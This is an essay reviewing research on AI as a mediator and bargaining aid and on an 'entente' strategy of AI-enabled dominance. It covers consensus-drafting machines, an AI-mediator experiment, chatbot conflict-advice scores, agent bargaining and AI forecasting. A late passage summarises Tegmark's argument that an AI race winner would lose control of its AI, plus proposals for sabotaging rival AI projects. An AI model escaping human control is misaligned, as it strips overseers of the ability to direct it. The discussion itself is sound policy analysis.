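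Critics question whether AI mediation should aim for consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes an argument by Volpe that Habermas never wanted discussion to aim at consensus, and that a machine optimized for it may get in the way of free debate. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) raise a more practical worry, that a machine seeking the approval of a very large group might write something short and bland. Diplomats already write this kind of text without AI, as the UN climate convention shows.

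The 2026 paper suggests handling large groups in layers. A thousand people would form 100 tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, then within each cluster of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. Participants could check the statement at every level. The paper also warns that a policy people support in principle may fail in practice if they don't trust one another.

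### A quarrel over a shirt

In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) gave people a small stake in reaching a deal, unlike the British volunteers, who lost nothing if they failed to agree. The 164 participants played a seller arguing with an AI customer about a basketball jersey, a refund and two hostile reviews. Some disputes had an AI mediator, some had an untrained human one and some had none. A seller could earn up to $3 extra from a good deal but got no bonus if either side walked away.

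The negative emotion in sellers' messages fell from 0.24 to 0.18, on a scale from 0 to 1, after the AI mediator spoke, while human mediators made no significant difference. The AI also proposed a trade-off at 38 percent of its opportunities, compared with 7 percent for the humans. Yet 47 percent of the disputes with an AI mediator ended without a deal, compared with 54 percent without a mediator and 58 percent with a human one. Differences of that size could easily be due to chance in a sample this small.

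Hale and Gratch also gave their mediators a list of how much each side cared about each issue, which diplomats rarely have. A government would worry that its rival might learn its real priorities from the mediator, and it would have good reason to exaggerate them.

Advising on real wars is harder. *AI Conflict Resolution Advice Has Improved but is Still Failing* (2026), from the Institute for Integrated Transitions (IFIT), reports a test of six leading chatbots on cases from Mexico, Sudan and Syria, where IFIT has worked. Their average score rose from 26.7 out of 100 in 2025 to 37.1 in 2026. The best, ChatGPT, scored 47, below the pass mark of 50. The scores depend on IFIT's own idea of good advice, but the test resembles diplomacy more than a quarrel over a shirt does, and the models are improving quickly.

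### Whose model would mediate?

A mediator has to seem neutral to both sides, and the most capable models are American. Researchers at the think tank CSIS asked eight models tens of thousands of questions on subjects such as deterrence, according to WBGO (2025). An expert quoted in WBHM's *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?* warns that one model may escalate a conflict where another would calm it, because the people who write the software build in their own biases. China and the United States would each have reason to suspect a mediator made in the other country.

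The two governments could choose a model together and use methods like those in the previous section to confirm that nobody had swapped it, but they still couldn't be sure that its training had left no hidden bias. Or each could use its own model to look for proposals that the other might accept. CSIS's *Strategic Headwinds* is a simulator of this kind for the war in Ukraine. It breaks a settlement into 20 items, such as territory and security guarantees, and users look for a package that gives every main party more than some minimum level of satisfaction. But the researchers worked largely from published proposals and news articles, and governments often publish demands they don't expect to win.

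Governments may not need to trust a mediator perfectly, since they can always reject a draft. At Camp David in 1978, American mediators wrote a single text, asked Egypt and Israel what was wrong with it, and revised it more than 20 times in 13 days. The Habermas Machine uses much the same procedure. The peace that followed Camp David has lasted, but the United States also gave both countries billions of dollars in aid and helped set up an observer force in the Sinai. A machine could have helped draft the text, but it could not have supplied the money or the observers.

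AI could still help countries with few diplomats. The World Economic Forum's *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global climate negotiations* (2025) describes a trial in Bonn of a tool meant to help groups of negotiators find where they agree. The account is favourable and quotes praise from OpenAI, whose models the tool uses.

### Agents that bargain for millions

Even with a fast mediator, people have to read drafts and write replies. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies human attention as the remaining limit and proposes AI representatives that deliberate for their users. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity, extends the idea from discussion to deals.

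The essay builds on the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that a polluter and its neighbours could reach a deal privately if bargaining cost nothing. In practice, finding everyone affected, negotiating with them and enforcing the deal costs too much, so governments impose general rules instead. Krier expects AI agents to remove most of that cost. A delivery truck's agent might find that the price for emitting diesel fumes on your street is high because your child has asthma, and then pay it or choose another route. If a factory wanted to pollute more, the agents of 10,000 residents could form a coalition at once and name a single price.

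Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, envisages AI agents that cheaply negotiate and verify on people's behalf. *The Coasean Singularity?* examines how such agents might change digital markets by making it much cheaper to search and make deals.

Krier acknowledges that the scheme needs a state. If the truck's owner refuses to pay, a court has to enforce payment. Somebody must also decide beforehand whether the factory has a right to pollute or the residents have a right to clean air, because that determines who pays whom. The state itself can always break its promises, since no higher authority can enforce them. Krier says only that agents might "perhaps one day" help with disputes between states.

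All three difficulties are worse between countries. No court can make a great power pay, and governments have argued for decades over whether poor countries have a right to emit as much as rich ones once did. The cost of bargaining is also a smaller part of the problem, because fewer than 200 governments take part in the climate talks and they already employ negotiators. COP31 failed even though all the parties were in the same place, so a cheaper way of exchanging offers would probably not have saved it.

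### Better forecasts and broken promises

Wars sometimes begin because two governments disagree about who would win. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that war is puzzling because it destroys things both sides could have shared, so some settlement should leave both better off than fighting. He argued that rivals may miss that settlement mainly because each knows things about its own strength that it won't reveal, and because neither can bind itself to keep a bargain later.

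AI might help when two sides disagree about who would win a war. Suppose that A and B dispute territory worth 100 and that each would lose 10 by fighting. A thinks it has a 70 percent chance of winning, so it expects 70 − 10 = 60 from war and won't settle for less. B thinks A's chance is only 40 percent, so B expects 60 − 10 = 50 from war and won't concede more than 50, which is too little for A. If both trusted a forecast that A had a 55 percent chance, they would both prefer any deal giving A between 45 and 65 to war.

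AI forecasts are now good enough to make this worth trying. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson of the forecasting site Metaculus reports that the ten best AI systems statistically tied with ten professional forecasters. But the chance of winning a war depends partly on secret weapons and plans, which a government would have to reveal to the forecaster. The side that expects to do badly may also reject the forecast.

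Better forecasts don't remove the second reason and can strengthen it. Suppose both sides learn that A's chance of winning will rise from 55 to 85 percent next year. A will then demand at least 75, leaving B with 25 at most. B expects 45 − 10 = 35 from fighting now, so it has a reason to attack before A gets stronger. A could prevent the war by promising not to use its new strength, but B has no reason to believe the promise. Einstein wanted a supranational authority to solve this problem. AI could make it worse, because a country that is pulling ahead in AI is in A's position.

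### Order imposed by the leader

A country or coalition might try to get so far ahead in AI that its rivals would have to accept its terms. Amodei discussed this in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He was very hopeful about medicine, where his doubts were mostly about access, and predicted that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. North (2025), a reader's commentary on the essay, reproduces a passage about people who might refuse AI's benefits, as some now refuse vaccines.

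In the essay, Amodei saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy and peace as he expected it to favour health. People would have to bring that outcome about, and he suggested a strategy called the entente, in which a coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, slow its adversaries' access to them and use AI to gain military superiority. The coalition would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. Its rivals would become isolated, until they were better off giving up the contest than continuing it.

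In his later essays, Amodei sounds less confident that anyone is ready for such power. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that it was "deeply unclear" whether our social and political systems are mature enough to wield it. In September, he still hoped for cures for most major diseases within 5 to 10 years and "a renaissance of democracy and freedom", but he now wanted to slow AI down. In November, he described a world with "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI", which makes a decisive lead harder to imagine.

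In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark calls the entente strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests. He argues that nobody yet knows how to control an AI more capable than people, so the winner of the race would lose control of its own AI. If he is right, the coalition could not use its lead to impose terms on other countries.

Even if a coalition could control its AI, its rivals would be in B's position until the coalition's lead was complete, and would have strong reason to act before then. Schmidt himself made this argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), where he, Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang predicted that states would sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate through AI, starting with spying and cyberattacks and perhaps ending with strikes on data centres. They hoped that fear of sabotage would deter such attempts, much as nuclear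 weapons deter attack.

China and Russia also have nuclear weapons. A coalition could not dictate terms to them unless its AI could find their submarines and mobile missiles or stop nearly every warhead. They would treat progress towards either ability as an emergency. Even the American monopoly on the atomic bomb did not make the Soviet Union accept the Baruch Plan.

Order imposed by force can also end when the balance of power changes. In 1919 the victors of the First World War limited the German army to 100,000 men. Germany secretly evaded the limit, then openly abandoned it in 1935. A lead in AI could end sooner, because rivals can steal or copy a model.

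Imposed order sometimes turns into voluntary cooperation. The Allies occupied West Germany and Japan after 1945, and both became willing partners of the countries that had defeated them. American aid and trade made the new order worth keeping, which supports Amodei's idea of sharing the benefits. But both countries had been totally defeated in war, and no country could do that to a nuclear power without risking its own cities.

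The strategy accepts much of Einstein's argument. Like him, it treats a power strong enough to restrain rival states as the route to peace, but it uses AI to create that power without their consent. Einstein had foreseen this alternative to agreement.

A coalition that preferred persuasion would have to convince its rivals that it would keep sharing AI's benefits after they gave up the contest. A promise would not be enough, because the coalition could break it once it had won. The coalition could instead give its rivals something it couldn't easily take back, such as large data centres on their territory with copies of the best models. The American consultants of 1946 had a similar idea for the atomic authority's plants. But every data centre the coalition gave away would reduce its lead.
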